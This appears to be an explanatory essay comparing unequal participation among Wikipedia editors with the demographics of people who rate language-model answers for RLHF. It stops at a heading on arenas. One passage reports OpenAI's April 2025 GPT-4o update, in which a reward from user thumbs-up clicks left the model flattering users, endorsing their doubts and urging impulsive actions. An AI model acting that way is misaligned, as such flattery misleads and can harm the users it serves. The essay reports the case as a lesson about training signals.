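# Whose preferences get amplified: unequal participation from Wikipedia editing to language-model preference data

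## What volunteer contributions and preference ratings have in common

Many online systems depend on what people choose to contribute. Volunteers write and correct Wikipedia's articles, forum members vote answers up or down, and people who use or test chatbots mark one reply as better than another. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have trained models on all three kinds of material. Plenty of people never contribute, so these systems reflect the preferences of those who do, especially the most frequent contributors. Anyone who chooses, regulates or trusts such a system may need to ask whose preferences it reflects.

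Researchers first studied this question in volunteer projects. Benkler (2002), in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, sought to explain why free software worked even though few of its programmers were following a manager's orders or responding to prices. He described a third way of organising work, *peer production*, in which many people volunteer to make a shared resource, such as an encyclopedia or an operating system, and choose their own tasks. Firms assign people to jobs and markets attract them with pay, while in peer production people find work they think they can do.

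Benkler saw self-selection as the great strength of peer production, because people usually know better than any manager what they are good at and willing to do. They also misjudge themselves, so nearly every successful project uses peer review or statistical filtering to weed out mistakes. These filters only work on what people submit, so they cannot fill the gap if, for example, nobody writes a good article about midwifery.

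That kind of gap comes from *self-selection*. People decide whether to take part, so participants differ from those who stay away. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors, for instance, have found far more men than women. How much this difference matters depends on the *target population*, the people whose preferences a system ought to reflect, such as its users or a country's adults.

Developers of language models often don't say which population their raters are meant to represent. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds three ideas of the raters' role in the technical literature. Raters may stand in for the designers, judging as the designers would if they had the time. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some right of their own to decide, in which case Coyne argues that they must be a random or representative selection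 of the public. OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used raters as stand-ins. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when choosing raters they marked down candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A pool chosen this way is skewed toward the researchers' views by design, so it would be odd to criticize it for not resembling the public unless the company claims that it does.

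### Ways of opting in

People opt in to these systems mainly by editing text, rating answers or promoting content. Editing takes the most work, as when a volunteer notices that a Wikipedia article gives the wrong date for a battle and corrects it. Rating an answer takes a second or two; a ChatGPT user might click the thumbs-up under a reply. People promote content with a vote or a link. Benkler's example was Google, which ranked pages by treating a link from one website to another as a vote of confidence, and gave more weight to links from sites that many others linked to. The person adding the link is only trying to make a page more useful, and Google collects the judgement as a by-product.

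A *rater* is anyone whose judgement of a model's answer is recorded. Raters include ordinary users, volunteers such as those who ranked replies for the open-source chatbot OpenAssistant, and visitors to an *arena*, a public website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Their judgements make up *preference data*, which consists of comparisons between two or more answers and ratings of single answers.

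Paid raters fit the comparison with Wikipedia least well, but they matter a great deal. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by a researcher who has trained many such models, reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular ones. Benkler's *Peer Production and Cooperation* distinguishes peer production from online labour markets of this sort. Raters still select themselves by deciding whether to sign up, but the company or its contractor then decides whom to keep, what instructions to give and how much work each person gets. Lambert lists as an open question whether paid raters follow the instructions or their own values.

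Developers have also turned volunteer work directly into preference data. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Askell and colleagues (2021) built sets of millions of training pairs from Reddit comments, answers on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. Volunteers' votes and reverts determined which text in each pair counted as better. After training on these pairs, models needed fewer purpose-made comparisons.

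In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took the idea much further at the Chinese company Alibaba. They collected about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, treated the answer with more net votes as preferred, and used the result in training the company's own language models. In a smaller trial, they used votes from the mathematics board alone. On a test built from arena visitors' choices, the mathematics-only version scored 62.9, against 62.8 for a version trained on Stack Exchange as a whole. This suggests that people who vote on mathematics answers have fairly similar preferences to people who vote on chatbot answers.

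As Wang and colleagues added more forum votes, their models got steadily better at spotting flawed answers but showed no such trend in predicting subjective preferences. They attribute this partly to a bias in some of the tests toward certain styles, such as longer answers. It may also mean that more votes from one community are a poor substitute for votes from another.

### Who is in the pool, and who does the work

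*Participation inequality* is the umbrella term for two facts: some groups contribute less than others, and a few people contribute most of the work. They are easy to run together and need separate measurements. *Pool composition* means the shares of different groups, by gender, age, country and so on, among the people who contribute. *Concentration* means how far the total of contributions comes from a small number of people. Here are three invented pools, each with 100 raters and 1,000 ratings:

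- Even pool: 50 women and 50 men give 10 ratings each.
- Concentrated pool: 50 women and 50 men take part, but five people give 181 ratings each and the other 95 give one each.
- Lopsided pool: 10 women and 90 men give 10 ratings each.

A survey of gender alone would not reveal the imbalance in the concentrated pool, and a count of ratings per person would not reveal the one in the lopsided pool. The two measures also interact. If the five busy raters in the concentrated pool are all men, women make up half the people in that pool but supply only 50 of its 1,000 ratings. That is 5%, half their share in the lopsided pool.

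Even a well-designed project can get most of its contributions from a few people. Benkler argued that a volunteer project works best when its tasks are small enough for people with little motivation, and when it can also absorb large contributions from people who want to make them. Such a project will attract many people who do very little and probably a few who do an enormous amount. Participation in paid rating could be more or less even than this, depending on how the employer assigns the work.

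### From one rater's choice to a model's behaviour

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or *RLHF*, usually follows. Developers fit a scoring model to human ratings, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

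The process begins with a prompt, such as Lambert's example of a user panicking about a presentation they have to make tomorrow. Suppose the model writes two answers. One briskly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop worrying. The other starts with sympathy and suggests a single run-through before resting. A rater reads both and picks one. Cases like this have no answer key, which is much of the reason for asking people. Some rating forms also record how strong the preference is. An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale for this, but trained only on which answer had won.

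Developers collect many of these choices and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives an answer a single score. It is usually a language model with its last part replaced so that it outputs a number instead of a word. Developers adjust it until the answers that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

Developers then train the original language model further. It writes several answers to each new prompt, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards the kind of answer that scored well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Raters need not see any of these answers. If they tended to prefer sympathetic answers in the comparisons they made, the reward model may well favour sympathy in replies about divorce or tax returns that none of them read. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly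 on the rated pairs, a method called direct preference optimization, but the raters' choices still drive the result.

Raters disagree, but an answer can have only one score, so their judgements have to be combined. When several people have rated the same answer, developers typically take a majority or an average. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that HelpSteer2, a public dataset from the chip company Nvidia, originally contained only the mean of five raters' scores. Nvidia released the individual ratings later. When each person has rated different answers, the reward model combines the judgements. It normally receives a prompt and an answer, but no record of who judged them. Both methods produce a single scale of better and worse, which is then applied to everybody.

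*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* likens building a preference dataset to running a survey, where a narrow choice of respondents can bias all later results. Another well-known weakness of surveys is that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether ratings reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. In two datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, so it does not simply average out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of what a model learns from ratings may therefore not reflect anyone's preferences.

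### What else shapes a model

Human ratings are one of several influences on a language model. Pretraining text comes first and is by far the largest in volume. The system card for Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026) lists publicly available internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data among the training material. Much internet text also comes from people who chose to write it, so self-selection affects the training data before anyone rates a response.

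Other models now do some of the rating as well. Lambert says the balance between human and AI ratings in the latest models is unknown, although leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but low in bias, while ratings by models are consistent but pass systematic biases on to the models trained on them. Low bias in this sense doesn't make human ratings representative, because a pool of raters can report its own tastes faithfully and still be a poor guide to anyone else's. Developers also write down principles for models to follow, and for tasks such as mathematics they can reward answers that pass an automatic check, without relying on human taste.

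OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company was already combining several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them into impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The update also reached users who had never clicked either button, and OpenAI gave no breakdown of those who had.

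It follows that a resemblance between a model and its raters proves little by itself, since the same trait could have come from the pretraining text, from another model or from a written rule. Working out whose preferences a system has absorbed takes a series of checks, and they are best done in this order:

1. Find out who takes part, and compare them with the target population.
2. Measure how unevenly they contribute, because a headcount can hide a handful of very busy people.
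3. Test whether the skew changes the content or the ratings. If the missing people would have written or chosen the same things, their absence has done no damage on this score.
4. Work out how training treats the differences that remain. It may preserve a disagreement, shrink it or turn the larger side's view into the only one.
5. Look for the effect in the finished model, and rule out the other sources as far as the evidence allows.
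6. Where the evidence comes from Wikipedia or another volunteer project, decide whether it holds for raters, many of whom are paid and follow instructions.
7. Choose a correction that fits the fault. Recruiting more women would do little for a pool in which five people still supply nine ratings out of ten.

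## Measuring who edits Wikipedia and why others do not

Wikipedia's public edit history usually identifies editors only by a pseudonym or an IP address. To learn how many editors are women, or how many live in Africa, researchers have to survey them. Self-selection therefore happens twice, in who edits and in who answers the survey. Most of the research concerns gender.

### Surveys of editors since 2008

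The best-known estimate of women's share of Wikipedia editors comes from a 2008 survey. From 29 October to 3 November, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that owns Wikipedia, and the United Nations University at Maastricht put a notice on every Wikipedia page inviting visitors to take the survey. *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* (Hill and Shaw, 2013) reports 179,192 respondents, about 0.4% of visitors in that period. A third of the respondents said that they edited Wikipedia or had done so in the past, and 12.7% of that group were women. The press reported the figure widely, and the Foundation set out to raise women's share to 25%.

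The Foundation has since surveyed editors without surveying readers at the same time. The table shows the results alongside the 2008 figure. The results of the second editor survey come from infoDOCKET's *Findings from New Wikipedia Editors Survey* (2012), and the 2017 and 2018 figures come from the Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights/2018 Report/Contributors* (2018). The 2020 figure comes second-hand from the website *Wikipedia as Advocacy*. The latest figure comes from *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025), an article by Wiki Education, a US non-profit that helps students and academics to edit.

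| Survey | People surveyed | Women |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2008 | Current and former editors, about 59,000 of the 179,192 respondents | 12.7% |
| April 2011 | Wikipedia editors | 9% |
| Follow-up, published April 2012 | Wikipedia editors | about 10% |
| 2017 | Contributors to Wikipedia and its sister projects | 9.3% |
| 2018 | Contributors to Wikipedia and its sister projects, 3,734 respondents | 8.8% |
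| 2020 report | Contributors to Wikipedia and its sister projects | about 12% |
| March–April 2024 | Editors worldwide | 14% |

The surveys differ too much to establish whether women's share really fell after 2008 and recovered after 2018, as it appears to in the figures. The 2008 figure includes people who had given up editing. In 2018 the Wikimedia Foundation chose usernames by how much they had edited in the previous six months, which left most of those people out. It also stopped sampling people who edited mainly in another language but sometimes in English. The share of respondents from the "Global North", roughly the richer countries, jumped from 64% to 81% in a year, and the Foundation suspected that its sampling was the cause. If a change of method can move that percentage by 17 points, it could easily move the share of women by three or four.

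Smaller groups are even harder to follow over time. In 2018, 13.6% of the 88 respondents from the English Wikipedia were women. Even if those 88 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 8% to 22%. By 2024 respondents could select more than one gender category, so the published percentages for women, men, gender-diverse people and those who preferred not to say add up to 103. Accounts also differ on the 2020 figure, which other accounts give as 15%.

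The Foundation seems to have doubted its lowest numbers. In 2019 its chief executive, Katherine Maher, said her team assumed that women made up 15–20% of contributors. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, found a somewhat more even gender balance in raw data from a separate survey of readers and contributors, but that survey covered a different population.

All of these surveys found a large majority of men, but it is hard to say whether women's share has grown since 2008. The Wikimedia Foundation planned to try other ways of distributing the survey in 2025 and to run the next full one in 2026, according to its *Community Insights* page. It also surveyed newcomers to the English Wikipedia in 2025, but Wikimedia Research's *Research Report N° 13* (2025) gives no breakdown by gender.

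Wiki Education puts women at 16–18% of editors in the United States, about a third of their share of the population. Black and Hispanic Americans are even more underrepresented. Black Americans make up 3% of US editors and 14.2% of the population, while Hispanic Americans make up 3.2% of editors and 19.5% of the population. Worldwide, nearly half the contributors in the 2018 survey lived in Western Europe and 0.7% lived in Africa.

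### Correcting the 2008 figure for who answered

Unlike later surveys, the 2008 survey was open to readers as well as editors, so its readers could be compared with a representative sample. In December 2008 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, telephoned a representative sample of 2,253 American adults and asked those who were online whether they looked things up on Wikipedia. Women made up 49.0% of the readers Pew found, but only 39.9% of the American readers who answered the notice on Wikipedia. The readership is unlikely to have changed much in the few weeks between the two surveys, so women were probably less willing than men to fill in the questionnaire. Hill and Shaw used this difference to estimate how many women editors the survey had missed.

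A rough version of their correction takes only a pocket calculator. It uses odds, meaning the share of women divided by the share of men:

1. Among US readers in the opt-in survey, the odds are 0.399/0.601 = 0.66.
2. Among readers in Pew's sample, they are 0.49/0.51 = 0.96.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.69. For every 100 men who answered, only 69 women did so from an equally large group of readers.
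4. Women were 17.8% of US editors in the opt-in survey, which is odds of 0.178/0.822 = 0.217. Dividing by 0.69 to put the missing women back gives 0.313.
5. Converted back to a share, that is 0.313/1.313, or about 23.9%.

This treats gender as the only thing that affected who answered. Hill and Shaw allowed for several traits at once with a method called propensity scoring. They combined Pew's readers with American adults from the opt-in survey, weighting Pew's respondents so that they stood for all US adult readers. Then they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates each person's probability *p* of answering the opt-in survey:

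ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × female + *b*₂ × age + …

The remaining terms cover education, marriage, children, immigration and whether the person was a student. The coefficient for women was −0.31, so their odds of answering were 27% lower than those of otherwise similar men (*e*^−0.31 ≈ 0.73). Parents were also less likely to answer, and people who had finished high school were much more likely to.

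The second step was to give every editor in the survey a weight of 1/*p*. An editor with a 1 in 20,000 chance of answering would count twice as much as one with a 1 in 10,000 chance, because each such answer represents twice as many people. With these weights, women's share rose from 17.8% to 22.7% of US editors and from 12.7% to 16.1% of all editors. Parents' share of US editors rose more, from 16.4% to 27.6%.

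The full model puts women at 22.7% of US editors and the quick check puts them at 23.9%, mainly because the quick check attributes the whole shortfall in women's responses to gender. Some of that shortfall was associated with other traits, such as age or having children, which the model counts separately. Replacing 0.69 with 0.73 in the quick calculation gives 22.8%, close to the published result, so the weights for the other traits must nearly cancel out in this case. The gender coefficient has a standard error of 0.10. Varying only that coefficient across its 95% confidence interval, the same calculation gives a range of about 19% to 26%.

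That range still depends on two assumptions that Hill and Shaw could not test. The first is that the traits recorded in both surveys account for everything that affected whether people responded. If people who enjoy arguing about Wikipedia were more likely to respond, and more of them were men, the model would not correct for this. The second is that whatever discouraged readers from responding discouraged editors in the same way. If women who edited were as likely to respond as men who edited, the original 17.8% needs no correction for gender, and if they were more likely to respond, it was already too high. Hill and Shaw were less worried about this because the survey also reached women who had stopped editing.

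The worldwide figure of 16.1% is less reliable, because it assumes that American readers' decisions about whether to answer the survey were typical of editors everywhere. There is good reason to doubt this, since native Russian speakers made up 24.3% of respondents while the Russian Wikipedia had only 2.5% of Wikipedia's readers, and the organisers could not explain the gap. The direction of the correction is plausible, but I would not rely on the figure to a tenth of a percentage point.

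Researchers cannot apply the same correction to the later surveys in the table because those surveys have no matching sample of readers. Hill and Shaw urged the Foundation to give future questionnaires to at least a random sample of readers as well.

### The steps before a first edit

Surveys of editors provide little information about people who never start editing. In *The Pipeline of Online Participation Inequalities*, Shaw and Hargittai (2018) surveyed about 1,500 American adults, whether or not they had ever edited. They divided the route to editing into four steps: hearing of Wikipedia, visiting it, knowing that anyone can edit it, and making an edit. People drop out at each step. *Why people don't contribute to Wikipedia*, a collection of research reviews by Redi, Page and colleagues, reports that 83% of internet users had visited the site but only 68% knew they could edit it.

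More educated, more skilled and younger people were more likely to complete every step. Income and race helped predict the early steps but not whether someone had edited. Gender mattered only in the later steps, where women were less likely to know that they could edit and less likely to have done so.

To see how much better awareness could help, suppose that 700 men and 600 women know they can edit Wikipedia, and that 10% of the men and 5% of the women try it. That makes 70 men and 30 women. If a campaign told another 100 women, and they tried editing at the same 5% rate, it would add five editors and raise women's share from 30% to 33%. The real proportions may differ, but even a very successful awareness campaign would not close a large gap between the rates at which men and women who know they can edit try it.

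*Mind the Skills Gap* (Hargittai and Shaw, 2015), an earlier study by the same researchers, looked at that last step in more detail. It followed 547 young adults who had entered an ethnically diverse American public university, surveying them in 2009 and 2012. The questionnaires were on paper so as not to favour people who were comfortable online. Nearly all the participants had read Wikipedia. By 2012, 38% of the men and 21% of the women had edited it at least once. Leaving out people whose teachers had set editing as coursework, the figures were 32% and 13%.

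The students had rated their understanding of 27 internet terms in 2009. By 2012, 15% of the lowest-scoring quarter had edited Wikipedia, compared with 40% of the highest-scoring quarter. With other traits held constant, only gender, internet skill and having had to edit for a class predicted editing. Low-skilled men and women were about equally unlikely to edit, and the gap between the sexes grew as skill increased.

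That last pattern is suggestive at best. The widening of the gap with skill was not statistically significant, and the gap can only be small in groups where hardly anyone edits. Skill explained only part of the difference between women and men. Women's odds of having edited were about 0.40 times men's before controlling for skill and about 0.49 times men's after.

Some of the gender gap probably opens after the first edit, a stage the pipeline leaves out. If equal numbers of men and women edited at the rates the students in this study did, excluding coursework, women would be about 29% of those who had ever edited. In the 2024 survey, they were 16–18% of US editors. The groups differ in age and the surveys are twelve years apart, so the comparison is loose. But Hargittai and Shaw also found that men were much more likely to have edited more than once. StoryData's *Wiki... Women?*, a feature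 drawing on research into the Spanish Wikipedia, reports that women there stop editing sooner.

### Competing explanations

In 2011 Sue Gardner, then head of the Wikimedia Foundation, used women's comments to compile a list of nine reasons for the gender gap among Wikipedia editors. They included awkward software, lack of time, lack of confidence and dislike of conflict. Researchers have tested some of these explanations much better than others.

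Evidence that confidence helps explain who edits is mixed. Hinnosaar (2019), in *Gender Inequality in New Media*, surveyed 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About a fifth had edited Wikipedia, and the proportion was almost twice as high among men as among women. Men's more frequent use of Wikipedia and greater belief in their own competence accounted for almost half of the gap, but both could result from editing as well as cause it. The sample was also unusual, because Shaw and Hargittai, in *Do the Online Activities of Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers*, found Mechanical Turk workers more active online than a national sample.

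Hargittai and Shaw had a better design for separating cause from effect, because they asked people in 2009 whether they felt confident changing a Wikipedia entry and then counted who had edited by 2012. Confidence did not predict editing once they allowed for other traits. However, their measure of skill may have picked up confidence too. Women tend to rate their own internet skills lower than men do, even though tests of actual performance have found no difference. Teaching some women to edit and only encouraging others could show whether skill or confidence matters more.

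Lack of time looks like a weaker explanation, at least for the young. In the same study, having a job made no significant difference, and only 3% of the group had children. Hinnosaar points out that American men and women have about the same amount of leisure, and that women write at least as many online reviews as men. But even after Hill and Shaw's correction, people with children made up 27.6% of US editors and 36.0% of readers, which could reflect a shortage of free time or just the large number of students among editors.

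Conflict is harder to study because the people it drives away are the hardest to survey. Very few women editors said in the Foundation's April 2011 survey that they had been harassed, but the survey probably missed women who had left because of harassment. Collier and Bear (2012) used the 2008 survey, which had reached former editors, and pointed to conflict, criticism and low confidence as reasons women stayed away. Lam and colleagues (2011) looked at behaviour instead and found that other editors were more likely to undo the work of new women editors. In a 2017 experiment on a site resembling Wikipedia, women tended to assume that other editors were men and to find their feedback more critical. These studies don't establish how much of the gap is due to conflict. Conflict could well explain why some women who start editing do not stay, but not why others don't know that they can edit.

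Wikipedia's sourcing rules may also discourage people from editing. Editors have to support what they write with published sources, and publishers long neglected women. A vice president of the Wikimedia Foundation made this argument at a 2025 event covered by Georgetown University. It is a good explanation for the shortage of articles about women, but a less obvious one for the shortage of women editors, since many women want to write about other subjects. I know of no test of whether the rules discourage women more than men.

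Editing Wikipedia required special markup for years, until the Wikimedia Foundation introduced VisualEditor, which lets people change a page much as they would a document. In *Research:Gender micro-survey*, the Foundation planned to test whether the gender mix of people opening new accounts changed when VisualEditor became the default, by asking them a single question about their gender. A before-and-after comparison like this could mistake the effect of some other change for the effect of the software. It would also measure who opens an account, not who becomes a regular editor.

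### Attempts to recruit and keep women

The Foundation missed its 25% target. Hinnosaar cites a BBC interview from August 2014 in which Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said the Foundation had "completely failed" to fix the imbalance. Ten years later, women made up 14% of editors worldwide. The target was also an odd measure of progress if Hill and Shaw's correction is right, because women would already have made up 22.7% of US editors in 2008. Hill and Shaw suggested that the Foundation might want to aim higher.

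Few attempts to recruit women have included a proper comparison group. Hinnosaar's experiment did, telling a randomly chosen part of the Mechanical Turk sample about gender inequality on Wikipedia. Afterwards, men and women were about equally likely to say that they would edit in future, but only because the men had become less interested. The information did not change the women's intentions, so the gap alone would have made the campaign look more successful than it was. The campaign did shift more of the participants' effort towards articles about women, which may be worthwhile in itself.

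Other experiments have aimed to increase contributions in general. Gallus (2017) tested whether symbolic awards kept editors on Wikipedia, but Hinnosaar notes that this and similar experiments did not examine gender. Wikimedia Research describes another experiment in which people contributed more when they could see how their knowledge mattered to Wikipedia. It acknowledges in the same report that researchers have run too few controlled experiments to meet the movement's needs.

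Most programmes have relied on outreach and support. The Foundation hoped that the Teahouse, a forum where newcomers can get friendly help, would bring in more women. Volunteers started a Gender Gap Task Force, and *Becoming Wikipedian women* (Jankowski, 2025) chronicles its decade of work. Others organised edit-a-thons, where people meet to write articles together. Researchers interviewed nine of the 47 participants in a 2015 edit-a-thon in Edinburgh and found that they wanted to change society's views, according to a summary by Redi and colleagues. Interviews with attendees can't show how many would have edited anyway, or how many kept editing. A few years into these efforts, Hargittai and Shaw saw no great change in the gender gap.

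Coursework has the clearest effect on who makes a first edit. In 2024, women made up 58% of the participants in Wiki Education's programmes, and 14.9% of participants were Black, five times the share among US editors. Assigning editing as coursework avoids self-selection because everyone in the class has to take part, including students who would never have thought of editing. But students may stop when the course ends, and Wiki Education's figures describe only who took part, so they can't show whether the programmes produce lasting editors.

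Campaigners have had more visible success in narrowing the gender gap in articles than among editors. In some fields, the usual gap in articles has reversed. Bayer and Czarking0 (2026) report in *Women in blue?* that female biology professors are now more likely than male ones to have a Wikipedia biography.

Changing who edits is getting harder because fewer people are joining. The Signpost (2026) reports that new registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. Suppose newcomers made up a fifth of active editors and half of them were women, a far higher share than any survey has found. If women were 14% of the other active editors, they would still make up only about 21% of the total.

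## Finding out who rates language models

The Wikimedia Foundation has to survey its editors because it knows so little about them. Companies that pay people to rate answers can learn more about them, since somebody has to screen, instruct and pay each rater, but they publish much less about their raters than the Foundation does about its editors. The most detailed figures come from small optional surveys in the early 2020s, and public arenas usually collect votes without asking who cast them. For many groups of raters, the best evidence of who they were is how they came to take part.

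### Paid contractors and crowdworkers

OpenAI described its raters in some of its earliest work on human feedback. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues hired and trained raters themselves instead of using a crowdsourcing site. They argued that where people might disagree about how a model should behave, the raters should include members of the groups it will affect. Their own raters varied in nationality, age and education, but were more likely to be White and American.

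OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of what AI companies have published about their training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers found these contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers favoured those who agreed with them. For legal reasons, the researchers could not hire by demographic group, so they asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech about, and tried to assemble a team that covered a broad range.

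Only 19 of the roughly 40 contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About three-quarters of them were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The published percentages correspond to nine men, eight women, one person who was nonbinary or other, and one who did not give a gender. By nationality, they correspond to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis and three Americans, among others. The gender of about 22 contractors is unknown, so women could have made up anywhere from about 20% to 75% of the pool, which makes the survey weak evidence that the pool was balanced.

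Chalkidis takes the survey to show that 53% of the contractors were based in Southeast Asia, but that figure is for ethnicity. Ten respondents described themselves as Southeast Asian, though only four were Filipino. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, so some of the Bangladeshi and Indian respondents probably chose Southeast Asian as the closest option.

About 80% of the prompts for training the reward model came from OpenAI's customers, not the contractors who rated the responses. The customers therefore decided what most of the ratings were about, and a description of the raters alone would leave them out. About 96% of all the project's prompts were in English.

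For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues mainly hired Americans with a "master" qualification on Mechanical Turk, and later added workers from Upwork. Chalkidis reports that they kept the most prolific workers and did not select them by agreement or other direct measures of rating quality. Men and women were almost equally represented, 68% of the workers were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Choosing people by how much they produced avoided selecting for the researchers' opinions, but it favoured those with many hours to spend on online piecework.

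In a related project, Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to provoke its models into harmful replies. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations, which usually took half an hour or less. Of the 115 workers who filled in a survey, 79% were White, compared with 75.8% in the US census, and 66% had a degree, compared with 32.9%. The difference in education is too large to be chance in a sample of this size, though the difference in race could easily be.

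*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), Google's paper on its chatbot of the same name, also gives demographic figures by task. Men made up 60% of the people who held conversations with the model, a task done largely by volunteers, and 53% of the American crowdworkers who rated its replies for safety. Only 4% of the safety raters were 65 or over.

These surveys are small, but together they suggest that paid pools had a much more even gender balance than Wikipedia. The pools skewed most clearly towards people with degrees, and few of their members were old. The paid raters of 2022 were therefore probably less likely than volunteers to pass on the tastes of young men to a model. A greater concern is that they may have underrepresented the views of people who left school at 16.

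### What companies have stopped publishing

Later models have no comparable figures. Chalkidis examined the documentation for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to September 2025, and scored it from 0 to 4 on ten questions, including how the company chose and prepared its raters. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had ever given detailed answers, and only about their early projects. What the companies have said since then about hiring raters amounts to very little:

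- OpenAI published nothing further on the subject for GPT-4 or its successors up to GPT-5.
- Anthropic said, for Claude 3 and again in similar words for Claude 4, that outside "data work platforms" engage and manage the people who compare and evaluate its models' answers.
- Google said that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but not whether these include preference ratings.
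- Meta described tests of reading, writing and judgement for the people who wrote example answers for Llama 2, but it is unclear whether raters took them too. For Llama 4 it mentioned only "vendors".
- Alibaba said that annotators ranked answers for its Qwen models, but not who they were.

Developers published less about their preference datasets as the datasets grew. Early projects collected between 50,000 and 200,000 comparisons, while Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2. Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the reduced disclosure, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention to reasoning and other new abilities, and the growing use of AI-generated feedback. In the documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4, the companies do not explain how they used human ratings, or even whether they used any.

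Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in 2022 that private companies were making decisions about preference data opaquely, and that researchers alone should not settle how an AI model ought to behave. They proposed that an independent organisation could build a high-quality dataset and give a wider range of people a say in it. They also released their own set of about 160,000 comparisons, which none of the other projects in Chalkidis's audit did with theirs.

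Since 2023, Chalkidis notes, several journalists have reported that companies outsource this work around the world, mainly to poorer countries. The reports don't show how much these workers contribute to any particular model. Who the raters are also depends on the type of work. If a company pays doctors to judge medical answers and programmers to judge code, its raters will be even more highly educated than those of 2022. They may be the right people to check a diagnosis, but their ratings are a poor guide to what most people consider a kind or tactful reply.

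The percentages from 2022 describe a few dozen contractors on one project and a few hundred crowdworkers on others. They are therefore not evidence about the people who rated a model released in 2026. Academic datasets such as PRISM and HUMAINE record raters' backgrounds, but only for the people their researchers recruited, not for the companies' own workforces.

### Volunteers

The closest equivalent to Wikipedia among rater pools is OpenAssistant, an open-source project that set out to build a free alternative to ChatGPT's training data. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and gave them 461,292 quality ratings.

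The project split the work into small tasks, much as Benkler recommended. A volunteer could write an opening prompt, reply to one as the assistant, label a message for quality or spam, or rank several replies. They could choose a type of task or let the website assign one. Volunteers wrote so many prompts that the organisers had to hold a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and the software merged their rankings into one. Under the guidelines, they were supposed to put accuracy and helpfulness first and not rank replies by their personal beliefs.

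Nobody screened the volunteers in advance, but other volunteers and moderators judged what they did. Spam reports could get a message removed, and moderators could delete everything a person had written. The project paid nothing, but it awarded points and published daily, weekly and all-time leaderboards. Volunteers earned many of the points for a reply only if other volunteers ranked it highly, which rewarded both careful work and writing what the existing community liked.

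Publicity visibly affected who took part. English and Spanish dominated the dataset. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large share of English to the project's origins among English-speaking machine-learning enthusiasts, and the large share of Spanish to promotion by prominent figures in the Spanish machine-learning community. A few well-known people could thus change the mix of languages in a worldwide dataset. There is no reason to think the Spanish speakers they reached were typical of Spanish speakers.

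Kilcher and colleagues report results from a survey of the volunteers, which was announced on the project's Discord server, a group chat. About 2% of the volunteers (270 people) answered. Of these, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. More than half had worked on other community projects before. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that the survey favours people who used Discord and were active at the time.

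The early Wikipedia surveys had the same problem, but Hill and Shaw could use a telephone poll of readers to estimate the bias in one of them. No such poll exists for OpenAssistant. Still, even if men were twice as likely as everyone else to answer, they would make up about 80% of the volunteers. The odds of a respondent being male were 0.891/0.109, or about 8.2 to 1, and halving them gives 4.1 to 1. The exact percentage is unreliable, but the pool was almost certainly heavily male unless the survey missed women on a much larger scale. The survey also counts every respondent equally, although a small number of volunteers did much of the work.

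### Visitors to arenas

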